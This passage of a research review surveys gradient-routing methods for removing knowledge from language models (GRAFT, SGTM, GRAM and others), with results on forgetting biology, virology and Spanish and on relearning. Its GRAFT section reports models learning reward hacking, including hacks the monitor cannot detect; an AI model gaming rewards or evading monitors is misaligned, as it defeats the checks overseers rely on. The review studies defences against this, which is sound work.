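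Their more ambitious proposals include routing abstract ideas such as honesty, which no single token identifies, and training specialised assistants with knowledge of physics but very little knowledge of human society or their own situation. They also want versions of a model with different capabilities for different users, an idea that Roland and colleagues have since pursued. Most of this depends on imposing structure without losing too much performance, and the researchers think that loss is the most likely reason for the agenda to fail. They tried to use ERA for unlearning by finetuning an existing model, but this did not work. By that stage, the model's representations of most concepts are already established.

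Finetuning may still work for behaviours that the model is only starting to learn. One proposal was to let a model learn reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend), but to confine the hacking to a part of the model that they could delete. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests this with a method named GRAFT. A monitor flags some kinds of hacking during reinforcement learning, and GRAFT routes the flagged behaviour into a separate adapter, which the developer removes before deployment.

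With the adapter in place, the model used one kind of hack, based on trivial tests, in up to 38% of its attempts. Removing the adapter reduced all kinds of hacking to nearly zero. The model also kept some of its gains on the intended tasks, measured against the model before reinforcement learning rather than a perfectly supervised one.

The most important test is hacking that the monitor couldn't detect. Penalising flagged attempts or leaving them out of training nearly eliminated detectable hacking, but the model still learned undetectable hacks at a high rate. GRAFT left less hacking in the deployed model than any method it was compared with. Before deletion, its model also showed no sign of having learned which hacks the monitor could catch. This fits the reasoning behind the gridworld, since training doesn't reward avoiding the monitor if being caught carries no penalty. In some cases,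 but not all, the adapter also influenced hacks in other environments, as absorption would predict.

GRAFT still needs a monitor that catches some of the hacking. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tests an approach that uses no labelled episodes. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that pushes its output towards a certain behaviour. The experiment used such a vector to set the adapters' starting weights, in the hope that gradients from hacking would collect in the adapter already biased towards hacking. This suppressed about 63% of the hacking, compared with nearly all of it when labels were available. According to the paper, the approach does not yet work in realistic conditions.

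### Concentrating a behaviour after pretraining

With all these methods, the developer chooses where in the model a behaviour will be stored before the model learns it. In a model that is already trained, the developer would first have to find the pathway that produces the behaviour, which may run through hundreds of connections. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains the model to use fewer connections for the behaviour.

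Each round of the method estimates how much every connection between attention heads and MLPs contributes to one behaviour, then cuts the weakest of the remaining connections, 30% of them at first. The method then trains a low-rank adapter to reproduce the original model's predictions using only the connections that are left. A round's changes are kept only if accuracy on the behaviour stays within 5 percentage points and the model's perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. The connections left at the end are called the circuit. On four simple behaviours in eight language models, the circuits were on average about an eighth the size of those that the best standard search found in the unchanged models.

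Senthil Kumar tests whether the circuit carries the behaviour by cutting it and leaving the other connections open. In this table, "random cut" means cutting the same number of connections at random.

| Behaviour | Accuracy with everything open | Circuit cut | Random cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two people receives something | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
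| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Completing the documentation of a function | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Cutting a connection here replaces its signal with the one from a similar prompt that has a different correct answer, so these falls don't indicate removal in the way that falls from deleting neurons would. For verbs, the replacement signal comes from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number, so it favours the wrong verb. That probably explains why accuracy fell to 22%. A model that had only lost the ability to match verbs to subjects would be guessing, and would score closer to 50%.

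The test also leaves the weights in place. For the task of choosing between two people, earlier research on GPT-2 had found eight backup attention heads that take over when the main ones stop working. The condensed circuit leaves out three of them, and those three might help the behaviour return if someone trained the model further. The method also raised perplexity by a median of 9% on Wikipedia text not used in the procedure, even with every connection open.

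## Selective gradient masking: removal when labels are incomplete

In the tree experiment, gradient routing still worked when half the forget stories had no label, but it left the model writing broken sentences. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is Shilov and colleagues' version of the method, meant to do less damage. They also measured how much a model learns from unlabelled forget data.

### How SGTM treats each kind of data

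SGTM reserves 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every block for the forget set. In the larger of the two main models, this comes to about 4.2 million of 254 million weights. These include the weights into the reserved neurons and those that carry their output back into the hidden state.

A classifier labels training text as "forget" or "retain" when it is confident, and leaves the rest unlabelled.

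| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole network | Gradients of all other weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled data | Whole network | Ordinary | All weights |
| Labelled retain data | Reserved weights set to zero | Ordinary | All except the reserved weights |

After training, an engineer sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on labelled retain data prepares the model for this, because the rest of the network learns to work without those weights. ERA did not include this kind of training, and its models needed some repair after deletion.

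As with DEMix, the rest of the network learns from any forget document that is given a retain label by mistake. Shilov and colleagues limit this risk by giving the retain label to only 10% to 25% of the retain data and leaving the rest unlabelled. In their tests with artificial labelling errors, the missed forget data was always unlabelled, so the tests don't show how much harm a wrong retain label would do.

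### Why it helps to mask weights instead of activations

The original method stops the gradient at a neuron's activation. An example with three weights in a row shows the problem with this. The output is a × b × c × input, and only weight a is reserved for forget data, so a forget example should change only a. If a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and the input is 1, the output is 2. If the correct output is 3 and the loss is ½(output − 3)², the ordinary gradients are −2 for a, −1 for b and −2 for c.

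An activation mask at the neuron that b feeds protects b, but it also blocks the gradient for a, which has to pass through the same neuron, so a isn't trained. Weight c, which multiplies the neuron's output, still gets its full gradient. SGTM instead computes all three gradients as usual and then discards those for b and c.

| Weight | Should a forget example change it? | Gradient with an activation mask | Gradient with SGTM |
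|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 0 | −2 |
| b | No | 0 | 0 |
| c | No | −2 | 0 |

In a real transformer, gradients also flow around a masked neuron through the hidden state, so early weights would get a distorted gradient instead of none, which still disturbs training. The original method also masked only some layers, while SGTM covers all of them.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on synthetic children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. The Spanish stories, which were the forget set, had more tokens than the English ones (718 million against 466 million) because the tokenizer was built mostly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces.

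With perfect labels, every Spanish story had a forget label. The researchers then moved a growing share of these stories into the unlabelled group. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data, which excluded the labelled Spanish stories but still contained the unlabelled ones.

A model can get a high forget loss just by giving Spanish words very low probabilities, which was a concern with ERA. To correct for this, the researchers trained one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. Each number raises or lowers its token's score by the same amount in every context. This can undo a blanket suppression of Spanish words, but it can't teach the model how to combine them.

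The filtered models' forget loss dropped quickly once the filter missed even a little Spanish. SGTM's forget loss fell much more slowly and was higher at every error rate above zero. SGTM also beat the original routing method at every rate, with a lower retain loss and a higher forget loss.

When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled (about 7 million tokens), SGTM's forget loss ended almost as high as that of a model trained on no Spanish. SGTM did somewhat worse on English, with a final retain loss about equal to what the model trained with the 99% filter had reached after 80% of its training.

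The researchers also varied how often the classifier made the opposite error of labeling English stories as Spanish. SGTM had a higher retain loss than filtering for most combinations of the two error rates, and the gap was widest when the classifier was good. SGTM's advantage in forgetting Spanish was largest when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish stories. Filtering matched it only when the classifier caught all of them.

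### How much the unlabelled data teaches

A forget loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Shilov and colleagues convert it into an amount of data. They train a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which shows what forget loss to expect from any given amount. They then look up the forget loss of an SGTM model after ablation and define

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same forget loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM's training data)

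When 20% of the Spanish data had no label, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. Its forget loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering always has 100% leakage by this definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses.

For the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The researchers repeated the measurement on models with about 8, 18 and 34 million weights, and larger models consistently leaked less. They reserved the same number of heads and neurons per block in every model, which was a smaller share of the weights in the larger models.

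This is encouraging, but the model sizes span only a factor of eight, and the larger models also trained on more data. Two languages are also about as easy to separate as any two subjects, since they share few words and the English stories teach almost no Spanish, whereas biology and medicine overlap far more.

The measure has two flaws that bias it in opposite directions. Shilov and colleagues left out the vocabulary correction here, so any general damage from ablation raises the forget loss and makes leakage look smaller. Labelled Spanish could also update the embeddings in this experiment, and whatever the model learned that way counts as leakage from the unlabelled part, which makes leakage look larger.

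### Evidence for absorption

Cloud and colleagues had offered absorption only as a conjecture. Shilov and colleagues tested it by running held-out stories through a finished SGTM model with every mask turned off, as if the stories were unlabelled. For each story they computed the relative gradient norm,

‖∇θ‖ / ‖θ‖

which is the length of the gradient for a group of weights divided by the length of the weights themselves. It measures how strongly a story would change that group in proportion to its size.

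Spanish stories had a larger relative effect on the reserved weights than on the rest, and English stories did the reverse. The reserved weights also got much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English, as absorption predicts.

The results for the other weights are less clear. Their gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from unlabelled Spanish, so gradient size alone does not seem to explain why they learn so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

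Dividing by the size of each group may also make the separation look cleaner than it is. The reserved weights are only about 2% of this model. If individual weights are of similar size in both groups, the rest of the network could receive a gradient seven times as long and still show the same relative change. The model had also already trained with perfect labels, so the experiment shows how unlabelled data would update a network that has already specialised, not one that is still specialising. Roland and colleagues, who also use absorption to explain their results, say it still needs direct investigation.

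### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens). Wikipedia's classifier gave each article one topic, and the articles labelled as biology, which contained 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. The researchers added no artificial errors because such labels are already imperfect. For example, an article about a disease is labelled as medicine even if half of it explains how a cell works.

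The experiments compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they trained more on the remaining topics.

To compare the results, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve loss = α·C^(−β), where C is the amount of training computation. The curve gives the computation an ordinary model would need to reach any given loss. The table lists the resulting compute penalties. A penalty of 38%, for example, means that ordinary training would reach the same loss with 38% less computation, and a negative penalty means it would need more.

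| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General topics | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept far more of the neighbouring subjects. A filter that discards whole articles can't easily do both, because it must either keep the biology in a medical article or lose the medicine. An experiment that removed articles on the military and warfare gave similar results.

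The biology figures are approximate. SGTM's 99% means that an ordinary model would need only 1% of the full computation, but the smallest model used to fit the curve was trained with about 1.8%, so the 99% is an extrapolation. All three methods removed most of what could be removed, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical in a case like this.

The SGTM paper gives the penalty on general topics as 5% in some places and 6% in others. Both figures compare SGTM with an ordinary model trained on everything. The penalty is larger compared with filtering, because the filtered models did better on general topics than the ordinary model. By the same curve, SGTM's result corresponds to about 14% less computation than the weak filter's and 17% less than the strict filter's. Commenting on the earlier routing method in an online forum, Sanderson argued that this kind of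 loss could be decisive for leading AI companies that care most about performance.

The researchers also checked whether SGTM's high forget loss came from a few words that the model had learned to avoid. It didn't seem to, since losses were moderately higher across many tokens in biology articles, not extremely high on a few. This is better evidence of lost knowledge than the ERA result, in which the model avoided the word "tree" in its writing.

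The original routing method did poorly on this task. Its final losses were about the same as the weakly filtered model's after a fifth of its training. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because all the methods used the same number of reserved heads and neurons, and the masks were set to zero instead of the negative values that ERA used for some words. Two looser versions of SGTM, which let forget data update some of the shared attention and MLP weights, ended with a lower retain loss than full SGTM. But at any given retain loss, they had forgotten less biology than full SGTM or either filter.

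### How quickly biology comes back

To test relearning, the researchers finetuned all of each model's weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the forget loss fell to that of a model trained on everything.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

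The whole dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles, so an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the developer had. RMU's protection was gone after a seventh as much training. This is strong evidence that SGTM doesn't just hide biology knowledge as RMU does.

However, SGTM's model was also slightly worse at everything else, which alone might make it relearn more slowly. To test this, Shilov and colleagues finetuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models on biology in the same way. These checkpoints, from steps 8,000 and 8,500 of 9,689, had about the same loss on general topics as SGTM's model.

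SGTM now took about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, so its small lead in the table probably came from being a weaker model overall. It stayed ahead of the strict filter for only about the first 100 steps. Its forget loss also fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, until the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM removes some biology knowledge only superficially and most of it more deeply. That seems right, and it makes SGTM about as resistant to relearning as a weak filter and still far more resistant than RMU.

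### Whether SGTM beats filtering

Shilov and colleagues claim that SGTM offers a better trade-off than filtering, but only at equal retain loss and with imperfect labels. They compare a fully trained SGTM model with a filtered model from earlier in training, when its retain loss is the same, and find that the SGTM model has less knowledge of the forbidden subject. This is a fair way to separate forgetting from general weakness, but a developer would normally finish training the filtered model and get better general performance. They do not expect SGTM to outperform a perfect filter, and in the Spanish experiment it didn't.

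Filters can also be more precise than either of theirs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They wanted to train models that lacked medical knowledge but kept knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in educational web text, using the words on both sides of each one, since "virus" might refer to a disease or a computer program. One version kept the marked tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a placeholder.

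At the same medical loss, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than models trained with document filtering. The two methods differed greatly in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion weights. An ordinary model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical loss of the token-filtering model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match that of the document-filtering model.

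This weakens the case for SGTM, because much of its advantage on Wikipedia came from articles that mix biology with other topics. A token filter could cut the paragraph about cells from a medical article and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford did not test SGTM, and Shilov and colleagues did not test a token filter, so it is unclear which would do better.

The two papers mostly agree that good labels are important. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that this can be partly remedied by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removes nearly all medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. Given enough computation, a large model can still learn the permitted subjects from what is left. But removing so much text also makes the model worse in general, so a developer with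 a poor classifier has to sacrifice some performance with either method.

They disagree more about scale. Shilov and colleagues expect filters to become less adequate as models grow. They cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful documents in the training set. That research found that the number of documents needed to change a model's behaviour hardly rises with the model's size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective over the whole range they tested, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, even though their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. They concede that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. The poisoning results concern documents that someone wrote to manipulate a model, so they may not apply well to ordinary text that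 a filter misses.

Roland and colleagues came closest to a replication by testing a related method with half of the labels missing. Their final model had as much knowledge of the forget subjects as an ordinary model has after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Two of SGTM's developers, Cem Anil and Alex Cloud, also worked on that project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

All of SGTM's results are loss measurements on small models. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too weak for tests of dangerous knowledge such as Li and colleagues' benchmark, on which the models would probably have scored close to chance with or without removal. They also note that biology made up 3.7% of the tokens, which is likely more than the share of dangerous text in a real training set. With fewer labelled examples, the reserved weights might not specialise enough to absorb what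 the model learns from unlabelled ones.

### The model before ablation

SGTM could in principle produce both a full model and a restricted one from the same training run. In the main Wikipedia experiment, though, the full model was poor at biology. Its compute penalty on biology was 85% even with the reserved weights switched on, because the labelled biology articles could train less than 2% of the network.

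This also complicates the absorption account, which requires the reserved weights to predict forget text well. A model this weak at biology still makes many errors that the other weights could learn to correct. The good result after ablation may therefore be due less to absorption than to the fact that the biology articles never trained the rest of the network.

Relaxing the separation helped the full model considerably. In one version, the researchers reserved 256 neurons per block instead of 64 and let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLP's output weights. The biology penalty before ablation fell from 85% to 30%, and performance on general topics was 1% better than an ordinary model's, measured in compute. After ablation, the biology penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering, so ablation left somewhat more biology knowledge in the model than filtering did.

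## GRAM: one training run, many combinations of capabilities

SGTM's main Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before ablation. This is a serious problem only for a developer who wants to give virologists the full version as well as offer a restricted one. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), published in July 2026, to make both versions useful and to let an operator switch knowledge of several subjects on and off separately.

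GRAM's goal is access control, which means giving each user only the capabilities they have permission to use. AI companies already restrict access by training models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that block dangerous queries, and reserving some models for vetted customers. But refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, where a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) may still reach it, and vetting controls access to a whole model, not to individual capabilities. With GRAM, a biosecurity laboratory could use a model with its virology module on, while everyone else uses the same model with that module off.

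### How the modules learn

In every block of the transformer, GRAM keeps one large MLP, called the core, and adds a small MLP for each restricted subject, or domain. The layer's output is the sum of whatever is switched on:

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

Here h_in is the hidden state entering the layer, E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the small modules, and mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. If only the virology module is also on, every layer outputs core(h_in) + virology(h_in). Unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, the modules don't share a total weight of 1, so switching on a second module doesn't reduce the weight of the first. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which would take 16 training runs to produce with data filtering.

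The label on each batch of training text, rather than a router, determines which weights take part. In the table, "core" also covers the attention heads, the embeddings and everything else that the domains share.

| Batch | On in the forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | Everything that is on |
| Virology text | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core only sometimes |
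| Unlabelled text | Core and every module | Everything |

Virology text runs through both the core and the virology module, so the module doesn't have to learn English and can learn mainly what the core lacks. Much of the general text runs through the core alone, as in SGTM.

Each group of weights also has its own optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. Common optimizers keep running averages of earlier gradients, so a single optimizer for the whole network could keep changing the core during a virology batch, even though the core is not supposed to learn from that batch.

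### The compute ratio

A rise in loss of 0.2 can mean very different things for different subjects and model sizes. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of ordinary training. They train an ordinary transformer on all the data (the baseline), measure its loss on each domain about 100 times along the way, and fit the curve

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are fitted numbers. Turning the curve around gives the step at which the baseline reached any particular loss ℓ:

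s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is this number for the model under test, divided by the same number for the finished baseline.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, with A = 8, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0. Its final loss on virology is 8 × 10,000^(−0.1), or about 3.18. If a GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.41, which the baseline reached after about 5,000 steps, the compute ratio is 0.5. The difference in predictions is fairly small, since a loss 0.23 higher means the model typically gives the right token a probability about 20% lower. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost half of what it knew.

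A good restricted model has a ratio near 1 on general text (the core score) and on the domains that stay on (the retain score), and a low ratio on the domains that are off (the forget score). Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty is roughly one minus this ratio, so a penalty of 38% corresponds to a ratio of about 0.62.

### Children's stories

The smallest experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions each got a module, and the other 44 topics were the general text. Roland and colleagues trained a GRAM model with 26 million weights and compared it with five filtered models, one trained on only the 44 general topics and four trained on those topics plus one of the others.

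They also trained an ordinary model on the general text only, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each domain. This was the strongest alternative to GRAM that they tested. The last column of the table gives the forget score after a brief relearning test on 128 sequences of text from each deleted topic.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
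| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's forget score of 0.77 means that, with the modules off, the model predicted stories on the deleted topics as well as the baseline did after 77% of its training. Nearly all of this ability must come from the other stories, because the filtered models scored 0.78 without training on the deleted topics. A story about aliens has the same grammar, plots and kinds of characters as any other children's story. The scores Roland and colleagues report vary a lot by topic. With every module off, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadlines and 0.90 on bygone eras, so deleting the module for bygone eras removed very little, because the model had learned most of the same things from other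 topics.

The deletion is easier to see in the model's writing. One prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. A filtered model also explained the noise with a robot.

DEMix had the lowest forget score in the table, but only because it performed poorly on everything. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core. Each DEMix expert has to learn basic language from its own domain's text, and the experts for the four special topics had little of it. This explains the retain score of 0.18, but it explains the core score of 0.25 less well, since the core expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. DEMix also makes all its experts the same size, so the core expert had no more neurons than an expert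 for a single topic, which may have been the larger problem. Experts of equal size were much better suited to the eight domains in the original DEMix experiments.

GRAM can handle more than four topics. With 20 of them, which together made up a fifth of the training text, the retain score stayed around 0.9 and the forget score remained well below it. (Thousands of individual sources need a different design, the subject of "NULLs: switching off individual sources in a language model".)

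### What the three settings trade off

The developer chooses the probability that the core learns from restricted text, which Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. In the stories experiment, raising it from 0 to 1 improved the core score from 0.90 to 0.97 and the retain score from 0.88 to 1.04, because the shared weights had more varied text to learn from. It also raised the forget score from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after finetuning. With a spread of 1, an attacker could quickly restore almost everything that deleting a module removes.

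The main experiments used values of 0.3 for stories and 0.5 for realistic data. With the realistic data, the core learned from about half of the virology batches, so deleting the virology module does not exactly remove what the model learned from them. The AI company Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, simplifies this in its summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology.

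Core robustness is the probability that a random module is on while the model trains on general text. At 0, the modules never learn to avoid interfering with performance on general text, and the model scored 0.98 on that text with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. Middle values brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, a module was always on during this training and the core came to depend on one, so its score with the modules off fell to 0.79. Raising this setting also lowered the retain score from 1.05 to 0.92, since part of the modules' training was on general text.

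The auxiliary factor sets how often the model trains on each restricted dataset relative to the dataset's natural share. A higher value helps the module learn its domain but reduces training on general text, because total training is fixed.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. The restricted domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Each had only about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The researchers included general scientific papers in the core data, in the same format as the restricted papers, so that a model without virology would not score badly just because it had never trained on text laid out like a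 paper.

The half-million tokens in the relearning test were 1.3% of each forgotten domain's training text, and each model could go through them up to 200 times. The scores are averages over five configurations: all modules off, and each of the four modules on by itself.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Forget after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
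| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt initially had the best forget score, but training on half a million tokens restored the knowledge almost to the level of a model that had never forgotten anything. This fits later work by Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

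GRAM resisted finetuning far better than MaxEnt, though not quite as well as filtering. The difference between 0.63 and 0.58 is larger than the uncertainty in either figure. It may come from the virology batches that the core was allowed to learn from, but Roland and colleagues didn't test this at the larger size.

GRAM's lead over filtering on retained domains (0.97 against 0.82) probably means less than it seems to. Roland and colleagues attribute it to transfer, because the GRAM model trains on all four restricted domains and each filtered model on at most one. But the baseline also had a training advantage, because each of its updates combined several kinds of text, while the other models at this size apparently used only one kind per update. In a check with 200 million weights, an ordinary model trained on one kind of text per update scored only 0.76 on the restricted domains. The researchers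 had compensated for this in GRAM by training it on restricted text three or four times as often.

Averages also hide large differences between the domains. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The Lisp ability almost disappeared because Lisp's syntax is unlike that of most other languages and the general text contained no Lisp code. Most of the cybersecurity ability survived, evidently because it comes from general text about computers. The base model under the LoRA adapters had never trained on the cybersecurity papers, yet it scored 0.72 on them with only its virology adapter on. Deleting the cybersecurity module would therefore leave a model that still predicts cybersecurity papers fairly well, and so would filtering those papers out of training.

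All of these scores measure how well a model predicts text. They don't show whether a model with a forget score of 0.5 could still help someone attack a computer network.

### Switching on several modules at once

During training, GRAM turns on at most one module at a time, except on unlabelled text, so it was uncertain whether the modules would work together. Roland and colleagues compared the 800-million-weight models with only the virology module on and with the modules for all four domains on.

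| | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Adding four LoRA adapters together clearly hurt performance. Each adapter had learned to correct the frozen base by itself, and the sum of four corrections can overshoot. GRAM did much better, though it still fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text, a noticeable drop for a user who wants every capability. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for why GRAM's modules combine more easily. Core robustness is a plausible reason, since it also trains every module on general text, where a module that adds too much would raise the loss.

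The GRAM paper doesn't report results for pairs or triples of modules, which make up ten of the sixteen combinations. Their results will probably fall between those of the two cases it reports.

### When half of the labels are missing

GRAM's advantage is clearest when much of the training text is unlabelled. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, so their shared weights learned virology from it. GRAM trained on that half with every module on, relying on absorption to concentrate the virology in the virology module.

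With all modules off, GRAM had a forget score of 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. After finetuning on restricted text, GRAM's forget score rose to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85 and LoRA reached 0.86. GRAM still did better, but it had lost more than half of its lead. Some of what seemed to be missing from the core was apparently still there and easy to recover.

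The test also favoured GRAM in some ways. A filter that misses half of the restricted text is very poor, given that O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98%. The missing labels were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers that never use the usual technical terms. If the missed examples don't resemble the labelled ones, the module may not absorb them. Finally, the researchers had to shrink each module from 10% to 1.25% of the size of the ordinary MLP before GRAM performed well in this setting, so a developer might need to know roughly how bad the labels are before training starts.

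### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight and kept the restricted text at 1% of the general text. These scores are for models with only the virology capability turned on.

| Weights | Forget: filtering | Forget: GRAM | Forget: LoRA | After finetuning: filtering | After finetuning: GRAM | After finetuning: LoRA |
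|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With all three methods, larger models forget more relative to the baseline, and GRAM's results stay close to those of filtering at every model size. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while more of a large model's training goes towards specialised facts, which it can't learn without the relevant papers. If they are right, removal in general may work better on larger models.

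But the compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models still perform better than smaller ones in the forgotten domains. A developer worried about what a restricted model could help someone do would care more about this absolute performance.

The finetuning scores need even more caution because the attacker has about half a million tokens at every model size. That is about 22% of the text on each domain in the original training set for the smallest model, and about 0.2% for the largest. Recovery would probably weaken as models grow even if larger models were no harder to attack in proportion to their training. The results suggest that an attacker needs more text to restore a larger model, but they don't show that the attacker needs a larger share of what the developer used.

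The two largest sizes had only one training run per method, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. The GRAM model with 5 billion weights had a retain score of 1.51 on virology, far above filtering (1.01) and LoRA (1.05), mostly because of its training setup. At that size, the researchers switched to combining several kinds of text in every update, which suits GRAM, but kept the extra virology training that had made up for the old procedure. They expect that GRAM would score about the same as the other methods with the right setting. The largest run is therefore a weak basis for extending the trend to models many times its size.

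Matching filtering may also be a weaker result than it sounds. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web text and trained models of up to about 1 billion weights on the rest. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to learn to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. That target was probably easy, because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages rather than papers. When Glarou and Jaggi added a step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, the model needed 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and its loss on general text hardly changed. Even this is tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining. The method also builds the restriction into all the weights, so the subject can't simply be switched back on.

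### Hosted models and published weights

A company that runs its own model can leave the modules in place and choose which to use for each customer. It can also turn a module partly on. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised the multiplier on a module's output from 0 to 1, the model's score on the module's domain climbed steadily to about 1, while its score on general text stayed flat. LoRA adapters allow the same adjustment.

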